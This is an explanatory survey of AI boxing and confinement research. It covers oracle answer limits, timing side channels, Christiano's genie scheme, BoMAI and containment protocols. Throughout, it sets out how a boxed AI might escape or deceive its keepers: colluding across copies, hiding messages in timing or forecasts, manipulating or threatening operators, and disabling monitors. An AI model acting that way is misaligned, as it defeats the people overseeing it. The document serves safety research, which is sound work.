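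If four answers carry risks of 1, 1, 1 and 5 in a million, an answer chosen at random carries an average risk of 2 in a million. A hostile AI would pick the last answer, for a risk of 5 in a million. The risk could reach the limit of 8 in a million only if a single answer carried all of it.

Superior knowledge does not help the AI get past this limit. Suppose "yes" and "no" each lead to disaster one time in a million, but in different circumstances, and only the AI knows which circumstances apply. It can then choose the harmful answer whenever there is one, so the risk is two in a million. The inequality holds in every set of circumstances, so it also holds on average. A reader of *A BOXED AI*, a LessWrong post about how many bits are safe, gave a similar example in which one of two answers might set off a chaotic chain of events that ends with burglars letting the AI out. The reader concluded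 that choosing between the answers could nearly double the AI's chance of release.

The limit is useful only if a random answer would carry little risk when the keepers believe it came from the AI. Another reader of the post proposed asking which of ten vaccine candidates would work best and how many weeks, from 1 to 12, to leave between the two doses. There are 120 possible answers, so a hostile AI could raise the risk at most 120-fold. But if one candidate in ten is deadly and the keepers would give the recommended vaccine to everybody at once, a random answer already carries a 10% risk and the limit is worthless. A clinical trial, which the reader also wanted, would make every answer safer.

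Repeated questions quickly use up the guarantee, because each yes-or-no reply doubles the number of possible answer sequences. The table assumes that a random sequence carries a total risk of one in a million.

| Yes-or-no answers | Possible sequences | Highest risk the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a million |
| 5 | 32 | 32 in a million |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 3.3% |
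| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

After 20 answers, the argument no longer guarantees that a disaster is unlikely, although it may still be very unlikely. One commenter on the post remarked that, if the operator is patient enough, "one bit at a time is unlimited bits". The limit on the risk would be much lower if a fresh AI answered each question and had no goals beyond that question. If a random answer always carried a risk of one in a million, regardless of earlier answers, the limits would add up instead of multiplying, and the total risk from 20 answers would be at most 40 in a million.

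### Counting every possible output

Computer-security researchers use the same inequality to limit leaks. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Smith considers an attacker who sees a program's output and has one guess at a secret. If the secret is a random 32-bit number, a blind guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. A program that reveals the last five bits has 32 possible outputs and raises that chance 32-fold, to one in 134 million.

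Smith measures the secret's safety by its *min-entropy*, which is log2 of 1 divided by the chance that the attacker's best guess is right. Here it falls from 32 bits to 27. When every value of the secret is equally likely and the program uses no randomness, the leak is log2 of the number of possible outputs. In an AI box, the secret corresponds to whatever the AI knows about the circumstances, and a disaster to a correct guess. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes a result, nicknamed the "miracle" theorem, that the same limit holds however one scores the attacker's success. The keepers can therefore use this limit without knowing what the AI is trying to achieve.

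Shannon's more familiar measure of information averages over all outputs, which can hide a serious leak. One of Smith's examples compares two programs that handle an 80-bit secret. Program A prints the whole secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints the last 11 bits. By Shannon's measure, A leaks about 10.2 bits and B leaks 11, so B looks slightly worse. But A reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while B always leaves 69 bits unknown. By min-entropy, A leaks about 77 bits. An oracle that nearly always answers "yes" or "no" but occasionally sends a long error report resembles program A, so its keepers have to count every error report it could send.

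Smith also points out that the number of possible outcomes can grow slowly or quickly as one-bit answers accumulate. Twenty tests of whether a password equals a particular guess have only 21 distinguishable outcomes, because either one of the guesses is right or none is, whereas twenty tests of whether a number is larger than some value can have 1,048,576. Keepers can use this by asking a series of yes-or-no questions and stopping for good at the first "yes". Twenty questions then allow only 21 transcripts, so the AI can raise the risk at most 21-fold above that of a random transcript.

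### Limiting what the AI knows

Another limit applies to the information an AI receives. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved that each bit a controller observes about a system lets it reduce the uncertainty about that system by at most one bit more than it could without looking. In their simplest example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can only switch the state or leave it alone. If both states are equally likely, a controller that cannot see the state cannot make the result more predictable. A controller that looks first gains one bit and can make the result 0 every time.

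Some AI-safety researchers have proposed boxing an AI by limiting its information about the outside world. If an escape requires a certain amount of this information, an AI that has less cannot carry it out, however intelligent it is. Chalmers similarly asked that as little information as possible leak into his simulated world.

The theorem measures how predictable a controller can make a system, not how much harm it can do. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. An AI that has to guess the password gets through about once in 10^15 attempts, while one that knows it gets through every time. Fifty bits of knowledge then give the AI a million bits of influence. Defenders of the approach reply that the password is useful only because of what the AI can do or learn afterwards, so the keepers have to block that as well. The *k*-fold limit already allows for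 the password example, since knowing which of the 2^50 possible passwords is right makes success exactly 2^50 times as likely as choosing at random.

A useful oracle also needs to know a lot. To choose among the 32 companies, it must understand their businesses and the people who trade their shares. Keeping an AI ignorant is more practical when its task needs no knowledge of the outside world, as in pure mathematics. Even then, the keepers must watch for accidental inputs, since a crude camera might pick up the vibrations of nearby voices.

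### Bits that nobody counted

The *k*-fold limit holds only if *k* includes everything about the reply that the AI can vary, including its timing, which is easy to overlook. A commenter on *A BOXED AI* considered a three-bit reply that has to arrive within one millisecond. A millisecond contains about 2^134 Planck times, the shortest intervals that physicists usually consider meaningful, so in principle the reply could carry 137 bits. No clock is nearly that precise, but one that measures microseconds can distinguish 1,000 moments in a millisecond, which turns eight possible replies into 8,000.

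Christiano's filter in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the AI can't send extra information through the timing of its answer. *A BOXED AI* describes a similar arrangement for a game of tic-tac-toe. A simple program reads the AI's first few bits as a move and passes the move on at the ten-second mark. If nothing has arrived by then, the program sends a random move.

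The random move prevents the AI from using silence as an extra answer. It carries only the average risk, so the *k*-fold limit still holds. But the keepers cannot tell whether they are reading the AI's answer or a random one.

A fixed reply time has to be long enough for the hardest question, which makes easy questions slow. Keepers who want faster replies could allow them after one, ten or 100 minutes, but they would have to multiply *k* by three. The time an encryption device takes can similarly reveal something about its secret key. A standard defence, called blinding, randomises the device's inputs. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, proved limits, in bits of min-entropy, on what an attacker can learn from the timing of a device that uses blinding.

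Refusals and crashes also convey information, so an AI that can say "yes", say "no", refuse or crash has four possible replies. Ten such replies allow 4^10, or 1,048,576, sequences, so the guarantee holds for only ten questions instead of 20. If somebody reads the log from a crash, the AI may be able to send thousands of bits at once. The keepers can prevent this by having the filter replace refusals, crashes and garbled messages with a random answer, and by deleting the log unread.

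The options have to come from somebody the AI cannot influence. If the AI drafts two 1,000-word plans and recommends one, the recommendation carries one bit, but the plans carry about 20,000 bits at the 10 bits per word that *A BOXED AI* assumes for English.

Even when people write the whole list, letting an AI pick several items from it can allow a huge number of possible answers. The post's author suggested collecting 200 research ideas from scientists and asking the AI which ten deserve more money. Naming one idea would allow only 200 answers, but naming ten allows about 2 × 10^16 combinations, or 54 bits, which is far too many for the *k*-fold limit to guarantee anything.

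### How short is short enough?

Nobody knows *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message. The worst-case model does not describe how *e* works, so it doesn't help estimate *K*. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect keepers who are unsure to settle for a much smaller list than they would like.

*A BOXED AI* tries to set limits on the safe length of an answer. For the lower limit, readers imagine the AI answering "no", then "yes", and consider whether they would let it out in either case. Anyone who would refuse both times can safely receive one bit. The upper limit comes from one of the role-playing games that the AI's player won, in which the gatekeeper remembered a conversation of about 14,000 words, or roughly 140,000 bits. A range from 1 to 140,000 bits gives little guidance, and a superintelligence might need far fewer bits than the human player did.

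There may be no single value of *K* to find. One commenter pointed out that 14,000 words of conversation might persuade someone to release the AI, whereas 140,000 separate forecasts of rain or no rain would have no chance of doing so. Another replied that the AI could encode a message in the forecasts and that somebody would eventually check. Both comments suggest that the danger depends on the number of bits and on how people interpret them. For example, a ten-digit telephone number takes only about 33 bits, but a keeper who calls it could end up talking to anyone.

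The *k*-fold limit replaces *K* with another unknown that is easier to estimate, the risk from a randomly chosen answer. The keepers can read a short list before the AI starts, remove any doubtful entries and rehearse what they would do with each of the others. Rehearsals alone could not show that the risk is as low as one in a million, because even 95% confidence would take about three million trials without a disaster. The risk estimate would therefore depend mostly on judgement.

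A mistake in the estimated random-answer risk does less damage than a mistake in *K*. If the random-answer risk is really ten in a million rather than one, the risk from one yes-or-no answer is at most 20 in a million instead of two. If the keepers overestimate *K*, the list may contain *e*, and an AI of the kind Armstrong and O'Rourke assume would certainly choose it.

### Inspecting the output bit by bit

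A proposal from 2026 would let a superintelligence send long answers, while a weaker but much faster AI inspected every bit and vetoed any that led towards a catastrophe. The argument is that physics allows only a finite number of distinct actions, as in a finite game, so a supervisor with enough time could examine every route to catastrophe without being as intelligent as the AI it was watching. The keepers would slow the superintelligence down to give the supervisor that time. At one bit every 1.3 seconds, a 50-page mathematical proof would take about a month to send.

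Splitting the message into bits gives the supervisor more chances to stop it but does not reduce the number of possible messages. The proposal relies on each bit having only two possible values to make the search manageable, and it treats looking 60 bits ahead as feasible, which means considering 2^60, or about 10^18, continuations. If the AI instead sent words or parts of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the same effort would cover only about four of them, but those four would carry about 62 bits, so the supervisor would see about equally far into the text.

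The estimate of 10^18 operations also allows only one operation per continuation. To judge a continuation properly, the supervisor would have to predict what people would do after reading it, which would take far more computation.

The number of possible physical states of a region the size of the Earth is finite, but the proposal acknowledges that no computer could search them all. It therefore groups them into broad categories, such as "all humans dead" and "not all humans dead". It is easy to tell which category the world is in now, but the supervisor has to predict which one a few more bits of text will eventually lead to.

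One critic objected that the AI could send a long series of harmless-looking messages and make the catastrophe depend on the last two bits. The proposal's author replied with the example of a military order that is complete except for its final word. The supervisor could guess that the word would be "weapons" and alert people before it arrived. Guessing ahead works when a message means what it appears to mean, but it would not reveal that a drug formula has an unknown side effect.

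If the supervisor cannot reliably recognise danger, the *k*-fold limit applies to the whole output, and each bit can double the risk. If a random answer had a one-in-a-million risk, the limit would no longer guarantee any safety after 20 bits, or 26 seconds into the month-long proof.

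## Resetting the AI between questions

A list of harmless answers protects people only if the AI cannot spread a dangerous message over several of them. To prevent this, keepers can try resetting the AI so that a fresh copy answers each question, or designing it to care only about the current episode, usually one question and its reward. A reset changes the AI's memory but not its goals, so these are separate precautions, although people often treat them as one.

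### Memory and goals

Suppose an AI wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them, and its operators reset it after every question. The second copy remembers nothing about the first, but it has the same code and goal, so each copy benefits from whatever the other achieves. They can work together without a shared memory. If the best plan is to send a ten-bit message in two halves, each copy can work out the whole message on its own and needs to know only which half to send. It may be able to infer this from the wording of the question. The operators may also unintentionally carry information between copies, because the first answer affects what they ask next.

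An AI that remembers everything but cares only about the current episode may know how to spread a message over 50 answers, but the benefit would arrive after the only reward it cares about. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider it crucial that a low-bandwidth oracle's reward be episodic.

A reset can still help against a weaker AI, which might need many conversations to learn how to influence its keepers. It does little against an AI that can work out the same plan from scratch each time, unless that AI's goals are also short-term.

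### Two halves of one message

Short-term goals are not enough if two episodes overlap. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine keepers who are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but who need a 10-bit answer, one of 1,024 possibilities. The keepers ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle has 32 possible outputs, all safe, but together these form 1,024 pairs, and nobody has checked that every pair is safe. If one pair spells out a message that gets both oracles released, each can send its half and collect far more reward than an honest answer would bring.

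Both oracles have a motive to do this because the keepers cannot score either half of the message until they have seen the other. Neither oracle has been rewarded when the keepers read the complete message, so both can still gain from a release.

The remedy is for the keepers to get the first half from one oracle, check it, reward that oracle and shut it down before starting a second oracle to get the other half. The first oracle then has nothing left to gain by the time the message is complete.

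Whether the keepers can reward the first oracle before asking the second depends on the question. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 molecules cures a disease, and the keepers have sorted them into 32 groups of 32. The first oracle names a group and the second names a molecule within it. If the keepers can mix a whole group into one sample and see whether the mixture works, they can reward the first oracle straight away. If the molecules interfere with one another, the keepers have to test all 32 molecules in the group separately, and they then know the answer without asking the second oracle.

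The second oracle can still choose among 32 endings, one of which might be dangerous. But the correct answer has already fixed the beginning, so another oracle can't tailor it to the ending.

One oracle can also spoil another's answer without collusion. A counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, is supposed to predict what would happen if nobody had read a prediction. Suppose its answer goes unread and its keepers then ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle foresees this, it will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out repeating a question in this way.

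### Christiano's genies

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano tried to extract a long answer from a hostile AI through many one-bit replies, each from a fresh copy. He compared the AI to a genie in a bottle that wants to destroy civilisation but cares even more about its own fate. In practice, this could be an AI whose goal is for someone to press its reward button before anyone presses its punishment button.

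To get a proof of some theorem, the keepers ask a copy of the AI for a proof of a particular kind, and a filter reports only whether the copy supplied a valid one. They press the reward button if it did and the punishment button if it didn't, then start a new copy and ask the next question. A copy can deceive the keepers only by withholding a proof it could have found, and they would punish it for that.

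In a toy example, proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the only valid proofs of up to four bits are 0110, 1011 and 1100. The proof 1011 contains a hidden threat.

| Question to a fresh copy | Honest result | What the keepers know |
|---|---|---|
| Can you find a proof 1 bit long? | No | |
| 2 bits long? | No | |
| 3 bits long? | No | |
| 4 bits long? | Yes | The proof has 4 bits |
| 4 bits long and starting with 0? | Yes | 0 _ _ _ |
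| Starting with 00? | No | 0 1 _ _ |
| Starting with 010? | No | 0 1 1 _ |
| Starting with 0110? | Yes | 0 1 1 0 |

The four-bit proof takes eight questions. In general, a proof of *n* bits takes *n* questions to find its length and another *n* to find its digits. The keepers end up with the shortest proof the AI can find. If there are several of that length, they get the one that comes first when 0 sorts before 1.

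The AI was supposed to have no control over which proof emerged, because the order of the questions determines it. To steer the keepers towards 1011, the copy that was asked for a proof starting with 0 would have to withhold 0110 and accept its punishment. Christiano wrote that the AI had "exactly zero influence" over the choice, in a sense he found hard to formalise. This would not make the answer safe if most valid answers were harmful. If nearly every cure for cancer also wiped out humanity, the method would probably produce a deadly one.

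A reader asked why the keepers could not ask a single question that demanded both a proof of the theorem and a proof that no shorter one exists. Christiano replied that the second proof would be far harder to find and probably too long for the filter to check. He was asking only for the shortest proof the AI could find.

### A trillion bits in 80 questions

At two questions per bit, a proof a trillion bits long would take two trillion questions. If each copy has ten minutes, as Christiano suggested, and the copies run one after another, the questions would take about 38 million years. He outlined a faster method that needs about 80 questions, or a little over 13 hours.

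The keepers can find the length by repeatedly halving the range. They ask for a proof of at most 500 billion bits, then at most 250 billion or 750 billion depending on the result, and so on. Forty questions are enough, because 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion.

Finding the digits one by one would still take a trillion questions, so the keepers add random constraints instead. Each constraint rules out about half of the possible strings. For example, the keepers might pick some positions at random and require an even number of 1s at those positions. If 1,000 valid proofs exist, about 500 satisfy one such constraint, about 250 satisfy two, and about one satisfies ten.

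The keepers do not know how many constraints to use because they do not know how many valid proofs there are. A string of a trillion bits can take at most 2^(one trillion) values, so they never need many more than a trillion constraints. They can find roughly the right number with another 40 questions, again halving the range each time. The filter then lets one last copy of the AI send an entire proof. With careful design, and except with negligible probability, the AI can find only one message that satisfies all the constraints. That message is a random valid proof instead of the first in order, but the AI still does not choose it.

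The *k*-fold limit on the risk from a short list gives no protection here, because 80 yes-or-no replies allow 2^80 possible sequences. The scheme is safe only if each copy cares more about its own reward than about anything it could achieve by staying silent.

### Coordination without communication

Yudkowsky objected that the copies could cooperate without contact. Each copy knows that the others run the same code and face similar questions, so whatever it concludes, they will probably conclude too. Under his timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way. The copies would need a plan so obvious that each would think of it alone, which game theorists call a Schelling point. For example, two people who have lost each other might both go to a famous landmark.

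Another commenter suggested one such plan, in which every copy aims for the first valid proof that contains a harmful message (1011 in the toy example). The copy asked for a proof starting with 0 stays silent and takes its punishment. The keepers conclude that the proof starts with 1, and the later copies lead them to 1011. Vladimir Nesov argued that the keepers should treat the copies as making a single decision, in which case dividing the question among them adds no security.

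Yudkowsky added that the copies would not need to share goals, as long as all of them did better by cooperating. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) models a similar idea mathematically for agents in parts of the universe that can never affect one another. An agent that cooperates gains evidence that similar agents elsewhere are cooperating too, and all of them can benefit even if they value different things.

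Christiano and the commenter jimrandomh replied that strictly selfish copies have nothing to gain from cooperating. Cooperation makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma because both prisoners do better if both stay silent than if both betray each other. But a genie gets its best possible fate by handing over a proof and its worst by withholding it. If a copy cares about its own fate above everything else, nothing the others do afterwards can compensate it for withholding the proof. Christiano said he would not mind if the copies could talk freely.

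This reply depends on goals that may be hard to build. Christiano had already warned that an AI might accept punishment if it trusted a later AI to escape and press its reward button many times, so he wanted the AI to care most about which button somebody pressed first. Jimrandomh defended the scheme's logic but doubted that a real AI's goals would fit it. An AI that took over the world might, for example, find an unforeseen way to undo its punishment.

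### Wei Dai's answer and the withdrawal

About two years later, Wei Dai pointed out that a copy might commit to cooperating before it knows whether it can find a proof. The argument comes from a puzzle in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In the puzzle, one AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples, and a perfectly reliable being called Omega gives one of them control of the universe, depending on the millionth digit of pi.

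| Millionth digit of pi | Who gets control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | The paperclip AI | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples |
| Even | The staples AI | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |

Before either AI knows the digit of pi, both would like to agree that whichever gets control will hand it over. The paperclip AI would exchange a 50% chance of 10^10 paperclips for a 50% chance of 10^20. Then it learns that the digit is odd. If it keeps the agreement, it gives up 10^10 paperclips and gets nothing in return, since the digit could never have been even.

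A genie about to search for a proof is in a similar position. In the toy example, the keepers punish five of the eight honest copies because no proof of the kind they asked for exists. Whether one exists is a mathematical fact, like the digit of pi, that a copy does not know before it searches. It might therefore commit to giving up its reward if it finds a proof, in order to help the copies that cannot. The reasoning "I have nothing to gain" applies to a copy that has already found a proof, but that copy may have made the commitment before it searched.

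The plan still has to offer the losing copies something they value. If a copy's goal is completely settled when the keepers press a button, a later escape cannot help it, and the selfish-copies reply still seems to hold. Christiano nevertheless withdrew the scheme, referring readers to comments by Wei Dai and by cousin_it, who had also worried about boxed AIs conspiring with one another. In an earlier note on the post, he had conceded that he could not prove that a rational AI with such goals would behave as he needed.

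In that earlier note, he compared his argument to one about Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers a person two boxes, one with $1,000 and one with either $1 million or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the second, and the predictor put the million in the second box only if it expected the person to take that box alone. Once the boxes are closed, taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking just the second. Yet people who take just the second box nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

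Christiano rejects the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but his claim that a copy has nothing to gain when it makes its choice has the same form. In another of his examples, which doesn't involve helping other copies, an AI that wants its reward button pressed might refuse to press it because it suspects that it is only a simulation and that somebody will press the real button only if the simulated AI refrains. To rule out such reasoning, he would have needed a way to prove theorems about what any rational agent will do, and nobody had one.

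Wei Dai's puzzle had no agreed solution either. One participant in the discussion of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* argued that an AI that knows the digit should keep control, because the other AI has nothing to offer in return. Wei Dai asked whether, before calculating the digit, that AI should replace itself with one that would hand over control. The participant changed sides several times and ended up unsure, as did Wei Dai. This uncertainty alone is a serious problem for keepers, who need to know in advance how the AI will reason.

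### Boxed Myopic AI

One way around the problem is to specify exactly how the AI makes its decisions. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) does this for a design called Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), which remembers all its earlier episodes but tries to maximise only the reward from the current one.

BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, so it learns from experience which actions bring high reward. A very capable reinforcement learner with long-term goals would have a reason to seize power, because it could then give itself maximum reward and stop anyone from interfering. Cohen and colleagues wanted to remove that reason while leaving the AI able to learn any task.

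BoMAI's computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps, which make up an episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode and records a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens. A time limit ensures that every episode ends, and the next one begins only when an operator is back inside and starts it.

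If the room lets no information out, BoMAI cannot affect anything outside while the door is shut. It can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Power over the outside world therefore cannot increase the current episode's reward, which is all BoMAI tries to maximise. The design also meets Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition for using several oracles, because the operator settles one episode's rewards before the next begins.

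When Cohen presented an early version in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one commenter asked whether BoMAI in episode 117 could trade rewards with itself in episodes 116 and 118, much as the genies might. Cohen answered that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist, meaning it considers only what its actions will cause. Such an agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Christiano could not assume that every rational AI reasons this way, but Cohen and colleagues defined BoMAI to do so.

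Another worry was that BoMAI might create a different kind of AI that does cooperate across episodes. To get the operator to build one, BoMAI would have to persuade them to leave the room, which would end the episode.

### How BoMAI learns

BoMAI starts with an enormous collection of world-models, which are programs that predict what the operator will type and what reward BoMAI will receive after any sequence of actions. It gives each model a starting probability and raises or lowers that probability as results come in. At the beginning of an episode, BoMAI picks the most probable model and plans the actions that would earn the most reward if that model were correct.

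Sometimes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions for a whole episode. This happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it, and becomes rarer as BoMAI runs out of things to learn. In the forum discussion, Cohen explained that BoMAI does not explore by itself because a sufficiently curious AI would have to try killing everyone to check that this was not a "weird cheat code" for more reward.

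Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, because people probably learn only a small part of what their observations could teach them. The proof assumes that BoMAI's collection of world models includes a correct one. For that to be plausible, the collection has to be so large that nobody could run BoMAI as defined.

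### The wrong idea of a reward

The sealed room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI must also believe that it is useless. One world-model might treat the reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number stored in a certain memory cell. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two models make identical predictions, so BoMAI cannot learn from experience which is right. If it adopts the second model, it may try to trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that eventually changes the memory cell.

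Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI prefer models that need little memory during an episode. A model may use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one. Its starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, each extra cell halves the probability, so 20 extra cells divide it by about a million.

This should favour models in which the outside world does not change while the door is shut. Between episodes, when memory use is not penalised, such a model can work out what happened outside. A model in which the current reward depends on future outside events has to calculate those events before it can predict the reward, so it has to use memory during the episode, when that use is penalised.

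### The theorem and its assumption

In the paper's terminology, a world-model is *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. An AI that plans with a benign model has no incentive to change the outside world. The main safety theorem shows that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

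With a small enough β, BoMAI almost certainly settles on models that need no more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate one. Its models also become arbitrarily accurate. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the perfectly accurate one, so the models BoMAI settles on must be benign.

The last step is the *Space Requirements Assumption*. It seems reasonable, because describing a room and the world outside it should take more memory than describing the room alone. A slightly inaccurate model could simplify the room and use the saved memory to track the outside world, but the assumption is that this becomes impossible once the model is accurate enough.

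Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence supporting the assumption in ten simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each task, they found the narrowest neural network that succeeded and compared its width with the number of quantities that describe the task's state. Tasks with more quantities generally needed wider networks. But two walking tasks, each described by 24 quantities, needed widths of 400 and 1,600, so the number of quantities isn't the only factor. The assumption concerns a small environment inside a larger one, and none of the comparisons involved that case. The paper presents the results only as a sign that experiments could test the assumption.

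### Before the limit

The theorem describes what BoMAI does eventually and does not limit the harm it might do before then. Christiano observed that each time a bad model misleads BoMAI into unusual behaviour, the model's predictions turn out to be wrong and BoMAI assigns it less probability. The model can therefore cause trouble only a finite number of times, but the theorem allows those failures, and even one could be disastrous.

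Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for describing how such a model might arise. A very short program could simulate a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that someone is using their universe to make predictions. They could predict accurately until BoMAI trusted them, then give false predictions that led BoMAI to serve the beings' ends. Christiano asked whether simulated beings like these would at some point dominate the design as it then stood. Cohen put the chance at about one in five and conceded that this was very high.

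The version under discussion penalised models for the computing time they used. In February 2020, Cohen announced a published version that penalises memory instead and called it much better. Its guarantee still applies only in the limit. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrated this early. It would probably learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

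A practical version would also have to replace BoMAI's impossible calculations with approximations. Cohen accepted that these could break the guarantee, most plausibly by letting programs with their own goals develop inside the AI. The three researchers published an extended version of the paper in 2021, but its safety result also covers only what the AI eventually learns.

### The operator in the room

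BoMAI has no reason to seek power outside, but it has a strong reason to influence the operator, who gives it rewards. The paper acknowledges that BoMAI will try to give answers that convince the operator, and that these will be correct only as far as the operator can tell. In the discussion, Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If BoMAI says "yes", the operator will leave and it will receive no reward for the remaining steps, so it answers "no" even when the right answer is "yes". The operator could remove this particular incentive by giving a single reward for the whole episode, which would then end.

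Another commenter argued that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be difficult, and thought that keepers could safely adjust the design if it turned out to be easy. For example, they could put a second person in the room to watch the operator and cancel the rewards as soon as anything looked suspicious. The paper suggests exposing a bad answer by sending in a team in a later episode to ask for the best argument against it. Wei Dai replied that this argument might be equally misleading, so the team would need a counterargument, then an answer to that, and so on through a rapidly growing number of possibilities.

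BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works only if the operator avoids even repeating what BoMAI said.

Wei Dai worried that BoMAI might cause harm unintentionally. To get a high reward, it might give the operator a persuasive but mistaken view of the world, which the operator would later spread to other people. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely because BoMAI would choose ideas only to please one person in a closed room, so any disastrous effect on everyone else would have to be accidental.

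## Leakproof protocols and side channels

Boxed Myopic AI's guarantee depends on a room that lets no information out while the door is shut, and a low-bandwidth oracle also needs confinement that is already secure. Some researchers have tried to specify such confinement, and others have measured how much information can leak out of it.

### Yampolskiy's protocol

Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* defines the AI confinement problem as keeping an AI in an environment where it can exchange information with the outside world only when the people in charge have authorised the exchange. The definition covers both the legitimate and the covert channels that Lampson described. An AI that gets unauthorised information across has escaped, even if no copy of it leaves its computer.

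Yampolskiy sorts communication with an AI into levels by how much information the two sides share, and his own protocol is close to the most restrictive level. People ask only *safe questions*, which a person could eventually answer without the AI, and the AI picks from a limited set of answers. Each answer should seem equally likely to be right, and a group of experts can review the question beforehand.

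In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer and no reason to prefer either. Each would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first, and the AI answers with a single bit. If exactly one of them works, people get the cure after three years with an honest AI and after six with a hostile one. Tossing a coin would take four and a half years on average, so a hostile AI delays the cure by 18 months compared with having no AI. The delay is this small because people test the cures themselves, whatever the AI recommends.

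One reader could not see how to construct such questions outside trivial cases, or how the rule would stop a superintelligence from getting people to relax it gradually.

The protocol also allows only unintelligent programs to supervise, maintain and communicate with the AI, and none of them may have the ability to release it. Nobody can persuade such a program, but it may have bugs, which is why Christiano wanted a checker simple enough to verify. Yampolskiy would also hide the AI's source code and hardware details from it and encrypt important modules so that it could run but not study them. Another reader asked why anyone with working homomorphic encryption would encrypt only part of the AI.

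In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely but hopes that the protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. He later argued in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and the University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024) reports that he believes the same of superintelligence.

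### Boxes that developers might use

Because developers dislike anything slow or awkward, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) sorts safeguards into three levels by how much inconvenience a team would accept.

| Level | Who might use it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Teams that do not expect to build a human-level AI and want something simple | Software sandboxes, firewalls, virtual machines |
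| Medium | Teams that may have a human-level AI and can bear modest costs | Specialised hardware, live outside supervision tested with drills |
| Heavy | Teams that need a box they can trust to hold a superintelligence | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, homomorphic encryption, a very inaccessible data centre |

They expected competition to rule out heavy containment, since a team that used it would fall behind its rivals. But light containment has a poor record. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had had a critical flaw within the previous two years, and people were still finding new flaws at a rate that suggested many more remained. They saw no reason to think any of these products could withstand an AI smarter than people.

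One proposal is to combine several dissimilar products in layers, so that an AI can attack an outer layer only after it has broken through the inner ones. If an AI had an independent 10% chance of getting through each of three layers, it would get through all three about once in a thousand attempts. The chances may not be independent, because all three products might rely on the same processor. Graphics processors, which do most of the computation in modern AI, are a particular worry because their control software is complicated and needs deep access to the hardware.

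The layers work best with *tripwires*, programs that watch for suspicious behaviour and shut the AI down. Without them, an AI can keep trying to escape and build on its earlier progress. Some tripwires would look for dangerous plans in the AI's thoughts, which requires a detailed understanding of how the AI works. Others would detect only that the AI had changed its own code or was running somewhere it should not be. The AI should not be able to read the tripwires' code, or it could look for a way around them. Developers might switch a tripwire off after too many false alarms.

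An AI on a computer disconnected from the internet, or air-gapped, could still falsify its test results, disable the monitors or leave something behind in the hardware. In slides published by MIRI, an AI-safety research institute, Babcock therefore also requires accurate logs, repeatable runs and a secure reset. Babcock warns that merely displaying an AI's output can be risky. A picture may exploit a bug in the program that opens it, and a text window may treat some characters as commands.

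Turchin (2021) combined all the ideas he could find into one idealised box, modelled on the layered safety systems of nuclear power plants. He thought enough independent measures might contain a human-level AI. He also thought any box would eventually fail, so people should run the AI only a limited number of times. If each run has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 10 runs and 63% after 100.

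### Superintelligences that check one another

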